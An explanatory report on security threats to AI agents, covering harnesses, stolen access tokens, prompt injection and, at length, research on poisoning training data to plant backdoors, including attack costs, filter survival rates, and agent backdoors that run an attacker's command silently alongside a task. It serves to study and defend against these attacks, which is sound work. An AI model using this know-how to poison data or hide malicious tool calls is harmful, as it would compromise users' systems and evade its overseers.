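# Model poisoning and stolen access tokens in AI agent systems, and how they differ from conventional security threats

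## What an agent deployment consists of, and what conventional security assumes

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, with tools that let the model's output change things such as files, customer accounts and servers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses much the same definition in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) and adds that organisations can deploy such systems with little or no human oversight.

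An attacker exploiting someone else's agent can target its behaviour or its authority. The behaviour comes from training, and model poisoning changes it by deliberately corrupting the training data or the finished model. The authority comes from access tokens, which are strings that other services accept as proof of permission. A thief who copies a token can often use it without touching the model. Both attacks resemble older attacks on software, and how closely depends on how an agent works and what security engineers have long assumed about programs.

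### How developers make a model

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that uses them to predict the next piece of text. Training sets the weights automatically, adjusting them example by example to improve the predictions.

Most developers publish little about how they do this. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026), a report from the Institute of Foundation Models at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, is an exception and documents every training stage of six models. The largest began with pretraining, in which it learned to predict the next piece of text over 15.1 trillion text tokens (pieces of words), drawn heavily from web pages but also from code, mathematics, scientific literature and multilingual text. The team also produced about 10 trillion synthetic text tokens for its pretraining data. Pretraining takes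 most of the computing power and gives a model most of its knowledge. No team can read that much text before training, so developers have to rely on automated filters.

A middle stage followed, with about 1.9 trillion text tokens of more carefully chosen material: long documents, reasoning, code, and records of agents at work. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) explains that developers of coding models add such records in bulk after pretraining because pretraining data usually contains almost no agent interactions.

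In post-training, the K2 Team used reinforcement learning to train a separate copy of the model for each of five domains, including tool use. Each copy acted in a practice environment, a program scored the outcome, and training adjusted the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The team then merged the copies into one model, which took a few minutes, and trained it further on worked demonstrations, a step called supervised fine-tuning. This step was partly to fix the merged model's trouble with unfamiliar harness formats. A harness is the software around a model that turns it into an agent.

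Training produces a set of files. For the largest K2-Horizon model, they hold about 379 billion numbers and take up 758 gigabytes. A programmer who opens them won't find a line that says what the model will do in a given situation.

Anyone may download these weights, which makes the model "open-weight". The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes another open-weight model, built for coding agents. That model has 80 billion parameters but activates only 3 billion when it runs, which reduces the compute it needs. The Qwen Team released a base version and a version tuned to follow instructions on two public hubs, Hugging Face and ModelScope.

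### One company's coding agent, and one tool call

Suppose a software company has an ordinary agent setup. It downloads an open-weight coding model from a public hub, fine-tunes it on its own code, and runs it inside a harness. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (Frontier Model Forum, 2026) describes the harness as managing everything except the model's reasoning: tools, memory, context and saved state. The harness saves notes after one task and loads them into later ones, which gives the agent a lasting memory. The agent can read the support tickets that customers write. It can also use two secrets: an access token with read and write permission for the company's code repository, and an API key for the cloud account that runs the company's product.

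A developer asks the agent to fix the fault described in a ticket. The agent then follows the loop that *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes for OpenAI's coding agent Codex. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, definitions of the available tools, a note on what the agent may touch, and the developer's request. In this example, it also adds the saved notes. It then runs the model on the prompt, and the model outputs either a final answer or a request for a tool call. Here it outputs a request, which is only text giving the name of the ticket-reading tool and the ticket's number. The harness reads the request, attaches the credential for the ticket system and sends it. The ticket system checks the credential and returns the ticket.

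The harness appends the request and the resulting ticket to the prompt and runs the model again. The model may next output a request to open a source file, and later a request to write the repaired file to the repository. The harness attaches the repository access token to the write request. The loop stops when the model produces a message for the developer instead of another tool call. Bolin says an agent could make hundreds of calls before that point. When the prompt grows too long for the model, Codex replaces it with a shorter representation of the conversation so far.

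In this arrangement, the harness holds the access token, so the token does not have to pass through the model. The repository accepts any request that carries the token, regardless of what caused the model to initiate it. Limits can also differ between tools. The sandbox in Codex restricts file and network access, but it covers only Codex's own shell tool, which runs commands on the machine. Tools that a user connects from outside servers have to enforce their own limits.

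### The two meanings of "token"

Text tokens are the units in which a model processes language, and they share only a name with access tokens. Before each run, software converts the prompt into integers, each pointing to an entry in a fixed vocabulary. The larger K2-Horizon models have vocabularies of 250,624 entries and the smallest has 64,256, so the same sentence becomes more text tokens in the smallest model. Developers measure both training data and maximum prompt length in text tokens.

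An access token is a secret that a service issues, often under a standard called OAuth, so that a program can use the service without a person's password. An API key does a similar job, and the word "credential" covers both. If an agent opens a file that contains an access token, the harness puts that secret into the prompt as ordinary text tokens, and the model can copy it into its output.

### Flaw, exploit, patch, permission

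Security engineers developed their idea of a vulnerability from ordinary programs. *Vulnerabilities* (2022), a page of the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), still defines a vulnerability in the classic way, as a weakness in the computational logic of software or hardware that does harm when exploited and that developers typically mitigate by changing code. Each catalogued flaw has a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, which ties it to particular versions of particular software.

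SQL injection, an attack on websites that is nearly thirty years old, illustrates the cycle of flaw, exploit and patch. The flaw is code that pastes what a visitor types into a form directly into a database command. The exploit is text that the database executes as part of that command, which lets the attacker extract or change records. The patch replaces the pasted command with a parameterised query, which sends the visitor's text separately so that the database never runs it as an instruction. Installing patches is routine work, and *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2022) classes it as preventive maintenance and a cost of doing business. Permissions limit the damage from flaws that have not yet been patched or discovered. If the site's database account can only read product descriptions, an attacker using SQL injection cannot read other data or change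 any records.

Conventional security depends on assumptions that engineers seldom need to state. The first is that a flaw has a location in the code that someone can find, and that a repair removes it. The second is that the same input gives the same result, so a tester can confirm both the flaw and the repair. The third is that a program uses its permissions only in ways its code specifies, so a careful reader of the code could, in principle, work out everything the program might do with them.

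The last of these holds less well for an agent. In traditional software, programmers largely fix the sequence of steps in advance. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent's steps can depend on the task and the input. The company's harness includes a tool for writing to the repository, but the model's output, rather than a line of code in the harness, determines when the tool runs.

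The official definition of a vulnerability is broader than the classic wording suggests. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August 2026, also count any set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate a security policy, so a vulnerability does not require a faulty line of code. The rules also allow, but do not require, a CVE number for a product that someone has modified to be malicious, for instance by planting a backdoor, a behaviour that stays hidden until something triggers it. A poisoned model could presumably qualify. But when the organisations that assign CVE numbers decide whether they have one vulnerability or two, they should consider whether each is independently fixable, and it is far from obvious how to apply that test to a model made up of 379 billion numbers.

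Prompt injection, a term that dates from 2022, is the best-known attack to which the SQL remedy does not apply. It is text in an agent's input that makes the agent follow an attacker's instructions. The attacker can type it in directly or leave it where an agent will fetch it later. In the example, a customer might report a billing fault and add a line asking the agent to change the login code. The harness appends the ticket to the prompt, and the model processes both the customer's line and the developer's request as text from which to predict the next token. David C (2025), a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, concludes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that developers may never be able to prevent the attack completely, because a model has no internal boundary between instructions and data. In his view, training a model to prioritize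 its proper instructions makes the attack harder but does not create that boundary. He would rather treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". (A confused deputy is a program with legitimate authority that someone without that authority induces to use it for them.) In practice, this means using ordinary code outside the model to limit what a deceived model can do. The Frontier Model Forum describes a strict version of this called CaMeL, in which an interpreter tracks where every piece of data came from and enforces security policies as each action runs. CaMeL contains the attack but does not make the model any less confusable. Unlike model poisoning, prompt injection leaves the weights unchanged, so the agent goes back to normal once the ticket is removed, unless a note about it has been saved to memory.

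### Behaviour and authority

The company's deployment gives an attacker several ways in, and they lead to different prizes.

| Part of the deployment | What an attacker could do | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Plant a hidden behaviour before the company downloads them, or through the data it uses for fine-tuning | Behaviour |
| Lasting memory | Leave an instruction that later tasks load | Behaviour |
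| Support tickets | Write text that the model treats as an instruction | Behaviour, while the text is in the prompt |
| Repository access token | Copy it and alter the company's code from elsewhere | Authority |
| Cloud API key | Copy it and use the company's servers and data | Authority |

Kim and colleagues consider model poisoning a severe but less practical threat because they assume the attacker already has access to the agent's internals. That seems right for a company that trains its own model securely. But the example company gets its weights from people it doesn't know, and an attacker could have tampered with them months before the company installed anything.

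The harm a corrupted behaviour can do depends on what the agent can access and change. The Frontier Model Forum notes that an injection with limited effect in a tightly confined agent could expose data or change systems without authorisation if the agent has broad access to files and stored credentials. It also cites the programmer Simon Willison's rule of thumb against combining private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. The company's agent has the first two, in the form of private code and customer-written tickets, and its cloud key may well provide the third.

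Research on agent vulnerabilities has focused more on inputs than on actions. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) reviewed 85 papers from 2023 to 2025 and found that 66 per cent dealt with attacks through the input, such as prompt injection. Only four papers (4.7 per cent) dealt with the action side, which covers tool misuse, code injection and sandbox escape. One reviewer classified most of the papers, but a second reviewer checked 15 of them and mostly agreed, and the gap is wide enough to remain even if many papers were misclassified. Understanding what happens to an agent's authority therefore requires evidence from incidents as well as experiments.

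NIST counts authentication flaws among the risks that agents share with other software, and poisoned data, planted backdoors and indirect prompt injection among the novel risks that come from using a model. NIST also asked for comments on agent security. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement among respondents that agents present novel threats, and that the fundamental principles of cybersecurity still apply but need adapting. The agreement on novelty is unsurprising because the request asked for threats "unique" to agents.

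This distinction may be too neat. People hid malicious functions in software long before language models existed, and the CVE Program's rules explicitly mention trojan horses. Access tokens are also old, but the Frontier Model Forum observes that the frameworks behind them, including OAuth, assume an application that behaves predictably. The company has instead given its repository access token to a program that may act on text in a customer's complaint. This leaves open which of these attacks are new in kind and which are existing attacks applied to agents.

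## How poisoned training data plants a hidden behaviour in a model

An attacker can poison training data by supplying some of the text, without access to the training software. The ordinary training procedure then sets the model's weights using that text, which teaches the model the hidden behaviour. Unlike SQL injection, this attack does not depend on faulty code, because the training program runs as intended on text that its developers would not have chosen.

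### What a poisoned document does to the weights

During pretraining, a model assigns a probability to every possible next text token, and training adjusts the weights so that the one that really came next becomes more probable. The model's error on a document $x$ is its loss:

$$\ell(\theta;x)=-\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights and $x_t$ for the text token at position $t$. A text token to which the model gave a low probability adds a lot to the loss and so causes a large adjustment. If the corpus contains $n$ clean documents $x_i$ and $m$ poisoned documents $\tilde{x}_j$, training tries to minimise the average over both:

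$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{n+m}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta;x_i)+\sum_{j=1}^{m}\ell(\theta;\tilde{x}_j)\right]$$

The procedure handles the two sums in the same way, since nothing marks a document as poisoned.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) used a simple kind of poisoned document. It begins with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a short trigger phrase and several hundred randomly chosen text tokens. A model that has not yet trained on such documents gives the random tokens almost no probability, so the loss on them is very large. Training gradually reduces this loss by making gibberish more probable only after the trigger. Making gibberish more probable everywhere would also reduce it, but would increase the loss on every clean document, and clean documents vastly outnumber poisoned ones. The narrower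 change avoids this because clean documents do not contain the trigger. Since random tokens cannot be predicted, the model can do no better after the trigger than spread its probability widely over the vocabulary, and text sampled from that distribution is gibberish.

Clean examples in the training data help the attacker because they confine the payload to prompts that contain the trigger. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model 161 times with different numbers of poisoned and clean examples. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of the 36 models that acquired the backdoor produced the payload on no more than 2 per cent of ordinary prompts, which lack the trigger. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, only 7 of the 27 models that acquired the backdoor stayed within that limit. Models that produce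 the payload more often on ordinary prompts are easier to catch, even for a tester who does not know the trigger.

A model's policy, written $\pi(y\mid x)$, is the probability it gives to each output $y$ for an input $x$. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) represents the trigger by a function $V$ that equals 1 for triggering inputs and 0 for all others. In these terms, the attacker wants

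$$\pi(y\mid x)=\begin{cases}\pi_{\text{malicious}}(y\mid x) & \text{if } V(x)=1\\[2pt] \pi_{\text{benign}}(y\mid x) & \text{if } V(x)=0\end{cases}$$

A trained model only approximates this, so it may miss some triggered inputs or respond to phrases that resemble the trigger. $V$ can also test for something other than a phrase. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists long text templates, topics and cross-lingual cues among the triggers in existing research.

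### Why ordinary tests look normal

If a share $\varepsilon$ of the training data is poisoned, the loss is a mixture, $L=(1-\varepsilon)L_{\text{clean}}+\varepsilon L_{\text{poison}}$. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) prove in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* that if the weights start at the lowest point of a smooth clean loss, a little poison moves them by an amount proportional to $\varepsilon$ but raises the clean loss only in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$. This happens for the same reason that a ball at the bottom of a bowl hardly rises when it is nudged sideways. In the largest model that Souly and colleagues trained, with 250 poisoned documents, $\varepsilon$ was about 1.6 millionths and $\varepsilon^2$ was less than three trillionths.

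When Halder and colleagues pretrained real language models, the damage to clean performance followed a fractional power of $\varepsilon$ rather than its square. They attribute this to rare but informative examples in the data and to training that stops before the loss reaches its minimum. They also corrupted a larger share of the data than backdoor attackers do, and did not plant a backdoor. In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) find the same square law for an actual backdoor, although in a model consisting of a single artificial neuron.

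A small amount of poison can change a model's behaviour because the loss on clean data does not rise equally steeply in every direction the weights can move. Where it rises steeply, the poison barely moves the weights. But some changes to the weights affect almost nothing except the response to the trigger. The loss on clean data is nearly flat in those directions, so the poisoned documents can move the weights a long way.

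Experiments with real models support this. Souly and colleagues poisoned Pythia, a public model with 6.9 billion parameters, and tested it on eight standard benchmarks. No score changed by more than one percentage point. The software company in the earlier example would therefore learn very little about backdoors from its downloaded model's benchmark scores.

### Who can poison what

Almost anyone can publish text on the web, so pretraining data is the most exposed to poisoning. But an outsider cannot choose which pages a developer will collect or which ones the filters will keep.

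Fine-tuning datasets are far smaller than pretraining datasets, and fewer people can contribute to them. Souly and colleagues note that developers often buy this data from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate, though researchers know less about how practical that would be. Li and colleagues describe another route, through companies that sell fine-tuning as a service. A customer uploads examples and gets access to the resulting model without handling its weights. A customer who uploads poisoned examples would normally affect only their own copy of the model, but that copy becomes a danger to others once the customer offers it for use.

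Preference data records which of two answers to the same prompt a person preferred. Developers use it to train a reward model, which scores answers, and then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. An attacker among the raters could mark the harmful answer as better whenever the prompt contains the trigger. The reward model would then learn to score harmful answers highly when the trigger is present, and the language model would learn to produce them. Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 attack on this stage by Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr.

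Attackers who hold a model's weights have the most control. They can train the model on any data they like, or edit the weights directly, and then publish the result. They can also publish an adapter, a small set of additional weights that other people merge into their own copy of a model. In *SilentCall*, the attacker publishes the model.

The example company depends on people in all these positions, because the developer of its coding model may have used all three kinds of data before releasing the weights.

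### How poisoned text reaches a training corpus

In 2023, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues described two ways to poison public training datasets. One applies to datasets distributed as lists of web addresses, where users download the content themselves. If one of the domains expires, an attacker can buy it and serve different content to everyone who downloads the dataset from then on. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey, puts the price of poisoning 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M this way at about $60. That would be about 40,000 of the dataset's roughly 400 million captioned images.

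The second route is Wikipedia, which anyone can edit. Carlini's group estimated that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 per cent of its text tokens, which would amount to about 0.27 per cent of Dolma, a public pretraining dataset. But Wikipedia's share varies widely between datasets. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) puts it at only 0.067 per cent of the documents in the newer Dolma 3, and examines the comment sections of ordinary websites instead.

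They broke the problem into steps. Common Crawl is a public archive of the web from which much pretraining data comes, and 3.4 per cent of the 181,857 archived pages they scanned had comments. The researchers posted nothing on live sites. They replaced existing comments with poisoned ones in the archived copies and ran these through the public tools behind Dolma 3. The program that extracts plain text from a page kept 71.9 per cent of the injected comments. Filters for such things as length, repetition, language and quality then let through 5.5 per cent of the pages that remained. The chance that an attempt on a random page ends up in the training data is the product of the three:

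$$0.034\times 0.719\times 0.055\approx 0.0013$$

An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the corpus would have to try to poison about 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to a million attempts and consider this feasible with automated commenting.

The real number is probably higher, for two reasons. First, some websites block automated posting in ways that an archived copy does not show, so fewer than 3.4 per cent of pages may be open to it. Second, the target of 250 comes from Souly and colleagues, whose poisoned documents averaged about 1,680 text tokens. The injected comments averaged only 37.5 words, on pages otherwise full of ordinary text, and nobody has shown that 250 of them, fewer than 10,000 words in total, are enough. However, the number could be lower if another developer's filters are looser than the single set used for this estimate.

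Some kinds of poison are lost before training. Common Crawl doesn't capture poison placed in advertisements, because it stores only the original page and advertising networks load the advertisements afterwards. Gibberish is lost if the developer has a model rewrite web pages before training on them, as some do. But this rewriting preserved about two-thirds of the false claims that Graf and colleagues had planted to bias a model's opinions.

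### Seventy-two poisoned models

Before 2025, researchers generally assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, so the attack would become harder as models grew and trained on more text. Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions, tested this by holding the number of poisoned documents constant.

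The researchers pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found to make the best use of computing power. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. For each of these eight combinations of model size and data amount, they trained models with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through the corpus. They used three random seeds for each setup, which produced 72 models in total.

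The payload was gibberish, which the team measured by perplexity, a score that is higher when text is less probable. They had each model continue 300 clean excerpts with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the outputs. An increase of more than 50 with the trigger meant the text was noticeably degraded. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training, but with 100 the attack failed at every size.

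In the charts Anthropic published with its summary of the study, the 600-million-parameter model ended with an increase of about 240, while the larger ones reached 400 or more. The 7-billion and 13-billion models began to produce gibberish after training on roughly 100 to 125 poisoned documents, and the smallest model after 150 to 250. So the larger models needed slightly fewer, if anything, and the runs with 100 documents seem to have ended just before the behaviour would have appeared.

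The percentages follow from simple arithmetic. Souly and colleagues give the poisoned share of the largest corpus as 0.00016 per cent. That share of 260 billion text tokens is about 416,000, or some 1,700 for each of the 250 documents. (Their own unrounded average is 1,680, which makes 420,000 in total.) The same 420,000 text tokens make up a very different share of each corpus:

| Model | Training corpus, in text tokens | Share taken up by 250 poisoned documents |
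|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters, half the usual data | 6 billion | 0.007% |
| 600 million parameters | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion parameters | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion parameters | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion parameters | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The share falls by a factor of 43 from the first row to the last. If attackers had to poison a fixed percentage of the corpus, an attack that barely succeeded on the smallest corpus would need more than 10,000 poisoned documents on the largest.

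### Why the count matters more than the share

A rough calculation suggests why the clean data makes so little difference. Training proceeds in batches, with one update to the weights per batch. Suppose a batch holds $B$ documents. On average, a fraction $\varepsilon=m/(n+m)$ of each update comes from poisoned documents, and one pass through the corpus takes $(n+m)/B$ updates. Multiplying the two gives the total influence of the poison:

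$$\frac{m}{n+m}\times\frac{n+m}{B}=\frac{m}{B}$$

The number of clean documents, $n$, drops out because a larger corpus dilutes the poison in each update but adds updates in the same proportion. The calculation assumes that the model loses little of the behaviour between one poisoned document and the next, and it ignores differences in how large and small models learn.

Souly and colleagues also resumed the training of Pythia from a halfway point and taught it to switch from English to German after the trigger. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1 to 5 per cent, but success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on so far. However, each example had less effect when many were packed into the same batch. The team suspects that a model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data, in which case the number of poisoned examples is only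 a proxy for the number of updates.

The pattern also held in fine-tuning. The team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed them. Every poisoned example had a clean counterpart in which the model refused, and the rest of the data was harmless. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. The German backdoor gave a similar result in GPT-3.5-turbo, which the team fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service. The model needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to switch language in more than 80 per cent of triggered answers. Those examples made up 5 to 9 per cent of the smallest dataset and less than 0.1 per cent of the largest.

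The number of poisoned examples needed is "near-constant", but it may still grow slightly with the dataset. A formula the researchers fitted to the GPT-3.5-turbo results implies that a dataset a hundred times larger requires about five more poisoned examples, though they warn that slightly different data could have produced a different formula. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, mattered much more than the amount of clean data. Reducing it by a factor of 16 raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90.

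Clean data can weaken a backdoor when it comes after the poison instead of alongside it. Souly and colleagues gave poisoned Pythia models at least 1,700 further updates on clean text, and the backdoor slowly weakened, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. In a separate experiment, they gave Pythia five fully poisoned batches near the end of its training, then about 1,000 clean updates. The model soon largely stopped reacting to phrases that only resembled the trigger, so the backdoor became more precise as it faded. The effect was clearer in fine-tuning, where training Llama on 100,000 clean examples after all the poisoned ones reduced the attack success rate to nearly zero.

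### Tests of the count in 2026

Pallakonda and colleagues tested whether planting a backdoor through fine-tuning depends on the number of poisoned examples or their share of the data. Their backdoor was a hidden tool call, which they counted as planted when the model made it in at least 90 per cent of requests containing the trigger. The number of poisoned examples again decided the outcome, but the threshold was much higher. No run succeeded with fewer than 750 examples, even when those 750 made up 49 per cent of the data, and success became common only from about 1,000. Near the threshold, results depended heavily on chance, and four runs that differed only in their random seed ended with success rates between 23 and 99.7 per cent. The amount of clean data varied only fourfold, so these experiments are a weaker test of dilution than those of Souly and colleagues, who varied it a hundredfold.

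The results in *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) are harder to explain by the number of poisoned examples alone. The researchers planted a persona that the model adopted when a certain first name appeared in the prompt. When they added clean examples to a fixed set of 600 poisoned ones, the behaviour at first became stronger. To check whether longer training was the cause, they trained Gemma-3-4b-it, a small Google model, on 20,600 examples for the same number of steps with different amounts of poison. The persona appeared at a rate of 77.3 per cent with 600 poisoned examples and 7.7 per cent with 100, so the extra steps alone could not explain the rise.

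Models learned the persona when the clean examples resembled the poisoned ones, but almost never did when the clean examples were general instruction data. A plausible explanation is that similar clean examples teach the model which detail distinguishes the poisoned ones. The same effect may have helped the poisoning work in the 2025 pretraining study, where each poisoned document began with an excerpt of ordinary text.

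Theory partly supports the finding that a constant number of poisoned examples can plant the behaviour. In Seddik and Seddik's single-neuron model, an attacker who reduces the poisoned share a hundredfold must make the trigger ten times stronger if the model's features stay fixed, but only about three times stronger if the neuron can learn a feature that detects the trigger. This helps to explain why dilution is a weak defence, but not why the number would stay constant, because the share still matters in this model.

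### How far the 250-document result extends

These studies suggest that the size of the clean corpus alone offers little protection. The figure of 250 documents is not a general threshold, because it comes from one payload and one way of training. Gibberish is also an unusually easy payload, because the model only has to stop producing sensible text. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned 0.1 per cent of a corpus of 100 billion text tokens in their main experiments to plant a backdoor that makes an agent run an attacker's command. The poisoned portion was roughly 240 times as much text as the 250 documents contained.

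The experiments also leave the largest models untested. The largest K2-Horizon model trained on 15.1 trillion text tokens in pretraining alone, 58 times the largest corpus in the 2025 study. If the number of poisoned documents needed stayed constant up to that scale, the same 250 documents would make up about 0.000003 per cent of the text. None of the 2026 experiments comes close to testing this, as Hu and colleagues stopped at 4 billion parameters and Graf and colleagues at 1.3 billion. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reasonably concludes that the 250-document result makes poisoning of the data pipeline more plausible but does not prove that so few documents could install a complex data-stealing policy in a frontier model.

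According to Anthropic's summary of the 250-document study, the researchers chose gibberish output as the behaviour to plant because they could measure it without further training. Anthropic also acknowledges that it remains unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. Earlier work had found it harder to plant backdoors that affect code or bypass safety training.

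They also answer the objection that an attacker cannot know which documents a developer will use. In their view, this uncertainty was always the attacker's main obstacle, and the number of documents was secondary, because someone who could guarantee the inclusion of a single web page could simply make that page longer. This is a fair reply, but it also means that the figure of 250 documents is a poor measure of how difficult an attack would be. The hard part is getting text past the crawler and the filters, which Graf and colleagues estimate takes about 750 attempts for every page that survives. They suggest that developers could close this particular route by removing comment sections before training.

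## Backdoors that make an agent act

A backdoor that makes a chatbot print gibberish wastes the user's time, but a backdoor in an agent can produce a tool call, which the harness carries out. Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) explain in *Kerkoporta* that the harness runs a call learned from poisoned data as it would any other, with its own permissions, which are often the same as the user's.

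At the example company, a phrase in a support ticket might trigger the backdoored agent to make a malicious change to the login code. The harness would supply the repository access token, so the attacker would not need a copy of it.

Users soon notice a payload that stops the agent from finishing its task, such as one that makes it delete its working directory. Syros and colleagues also built payloads that run alongside the task. The agent then completes the work, and its final message need not mention the payload's actions.

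A backdoor that produces a tool call is harder to plant than one that produces gibberish, because a command has to be nearly exact to work. Developers also put a pretrained model through several more stages of training to make it an agent, and any of these stages might overwrite the backdoor.

### Planting a command through pretraining

Hu and colleagues tested whether an attacker who can only add text to the pretraining data could make the finished agent run a command. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, using the architecture of Qwen3, an open-weight model family. The training data for each model was 100 billion tokens of filtered web text, of which at most 0.1 per cent was poison. The payload was a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it. The attacker can rewrite that script at any time, so a behaviour fixed in the weights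 can serve new purposes after the model's release.

Post-training had three stages, all with clean data. The first was supervised fine-tuning on about 144,000 examples of terminal work, general instructions and safe answers. The second was direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. The third was reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks that a program could score.

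The researchers compared two kinds of poisoned document. The first demonstrates the behaviour through an invented conversation in which the user's message contains the trigger and the assistant replies with the command. The second states the rule as a fact in ordinary prose. For instance, a note about a routine software change might mention that a certain kind of file path now calls for the command. A language model wrote both kinds, covering 500 topics in each of 20 technical domains, in styles ranging from changelogs to forum answers.

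They also compared a rare trigger with an ordinary one. The rare trigger was a string of unusual characters that an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The ordinary trigger was any file path containing the name of a particular company. Legitimate requests at that company can contain such a path, so the attacker doesn't have to send the agent anything.

Statements worked far better than demonstrations. In the finished 4-billion-parameter model, with 32 attempts per prompt, the ordinary trigger succeeded on 92.7 per cent of prompts after poisoning with statements and on 3.2 per cent after poisoning with demonstrations. For the rare trigger, the figures were 10.5 and 0.0 per cent. Hu and colleagues suggest that later training on clean conversations overwrites the pattern of response that demonstrations teach, but never contradicts what statements teach, which is something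 more like a belief. They did not test this directly. Whatever the reason, a filter that looks for fake conversations would miss the statements, which were the more effective poison.

With statements as the poison, the finished agents scored as follows. Each figure is the average of three training runs.

| Trigger | Attempts allowed per prompt | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
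| Ordinary | 32 | 13.1% | 51.9% | 92.7% |
| Ordinary | 1 | 0.7% | 10.9% | 50.9% |
| Rare | 32 | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% |
| Rare | 1 | 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.8% |

The averages don't show how much the results varied between runs. With the ordinary trigger and 32 attempts, the three 1.7-billion-parameter models ranged from 24.4 to 83.5 per cent. The 4-billion-parameter models were more consistent, at 87.9 to 96.7 per cent.

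Post-training did little to remove the backdoor, and one stage strengthened it. Before fine-tuning, the 4-billion-parameter models produced the command on an average of 30.2 per cent of prompts with the ordinary trigger. Supervised fine-tuning, which taught them the conversation format, raised this to 92.0 per cent, and the two later stages barely changed it.

### One success in 32 attempts

The researchers ran each of about 1,000 test prompts 32 times and counted the prompt as a success if the command appeared in at least one output. They argue that a deployed agent will meet the trigger many times and that the attacker needs only one success. This seems reasonable, especially since a failed attempt looks like normal behaviour. But the 92.7 per cent success rate is much higher than the chance that a single request goes wrong.

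If every attempt succeeded independently with the same probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in 32 would be

$$1-(1-p)^{32}$$

This formula does not match the measured results. Working backwards from a result of 92.7 per cent gives a $p$ of about 7.9 per cent, but the paper's appendix gives the measured single-attempt rate as 50.9 per cent. For a single-attempt rate of 1.8 per cent, the formula predicts success on 44 per cent of prompts, but the researchers found 10.5 per cent.

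The reason is that $p$ differs from prompt to prompt. If $p_i$ is the probability for prompt $i$, the expected result over $N$ prompts is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1-(1-p_i)^{32}\right]$$

Suppose half the prompts always produce the command and the other half never do. The success rate is then 50 per cent with one attempt and still 50 per cent with 32, although the formula with $p=0.5$ gives almost 100 per cent. The models in the study were less extreme, but some prompts clearly set off the backdoor much more readily than others. Averaging over three unequal training runs adds to the discrepancy.

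An attacker therefore gains more by getting the trigger into many different tasks than by having the agent repeat one. The formula does apply to a single model when 32 tasks are drawn at random from the test set. With the rare trigger, it gives about a 6 per cent chance of at least one success for the weakest of the three 4-billion-parameter models and about 73 per cent for the strongest.

### Controls, and a gap in them

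Models trained without poison never produced the command, with or without a trigger. After post-training, the poisoned models never produced it in response to a separate set of 300 ordinary command-line requests. When Hu and colleagues removed the rare trigger from its test prompts or replaced it with a harmless identifier, the command appeared in at most 0.06 per cent of outputs.

The poisoned models also performed normally on benchmarks. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5 per cent on five standard tests, compared with 58.3 per cent for the clean model. On the command-line requests, the finished 4-billion-parameter poisoned agents matched the reference command exactly 11.5 per cent of the time, compared with 11.9 per cent for the clean agent. The backdoor could not be detected from these scores, but they also show that the agents were not very capable.

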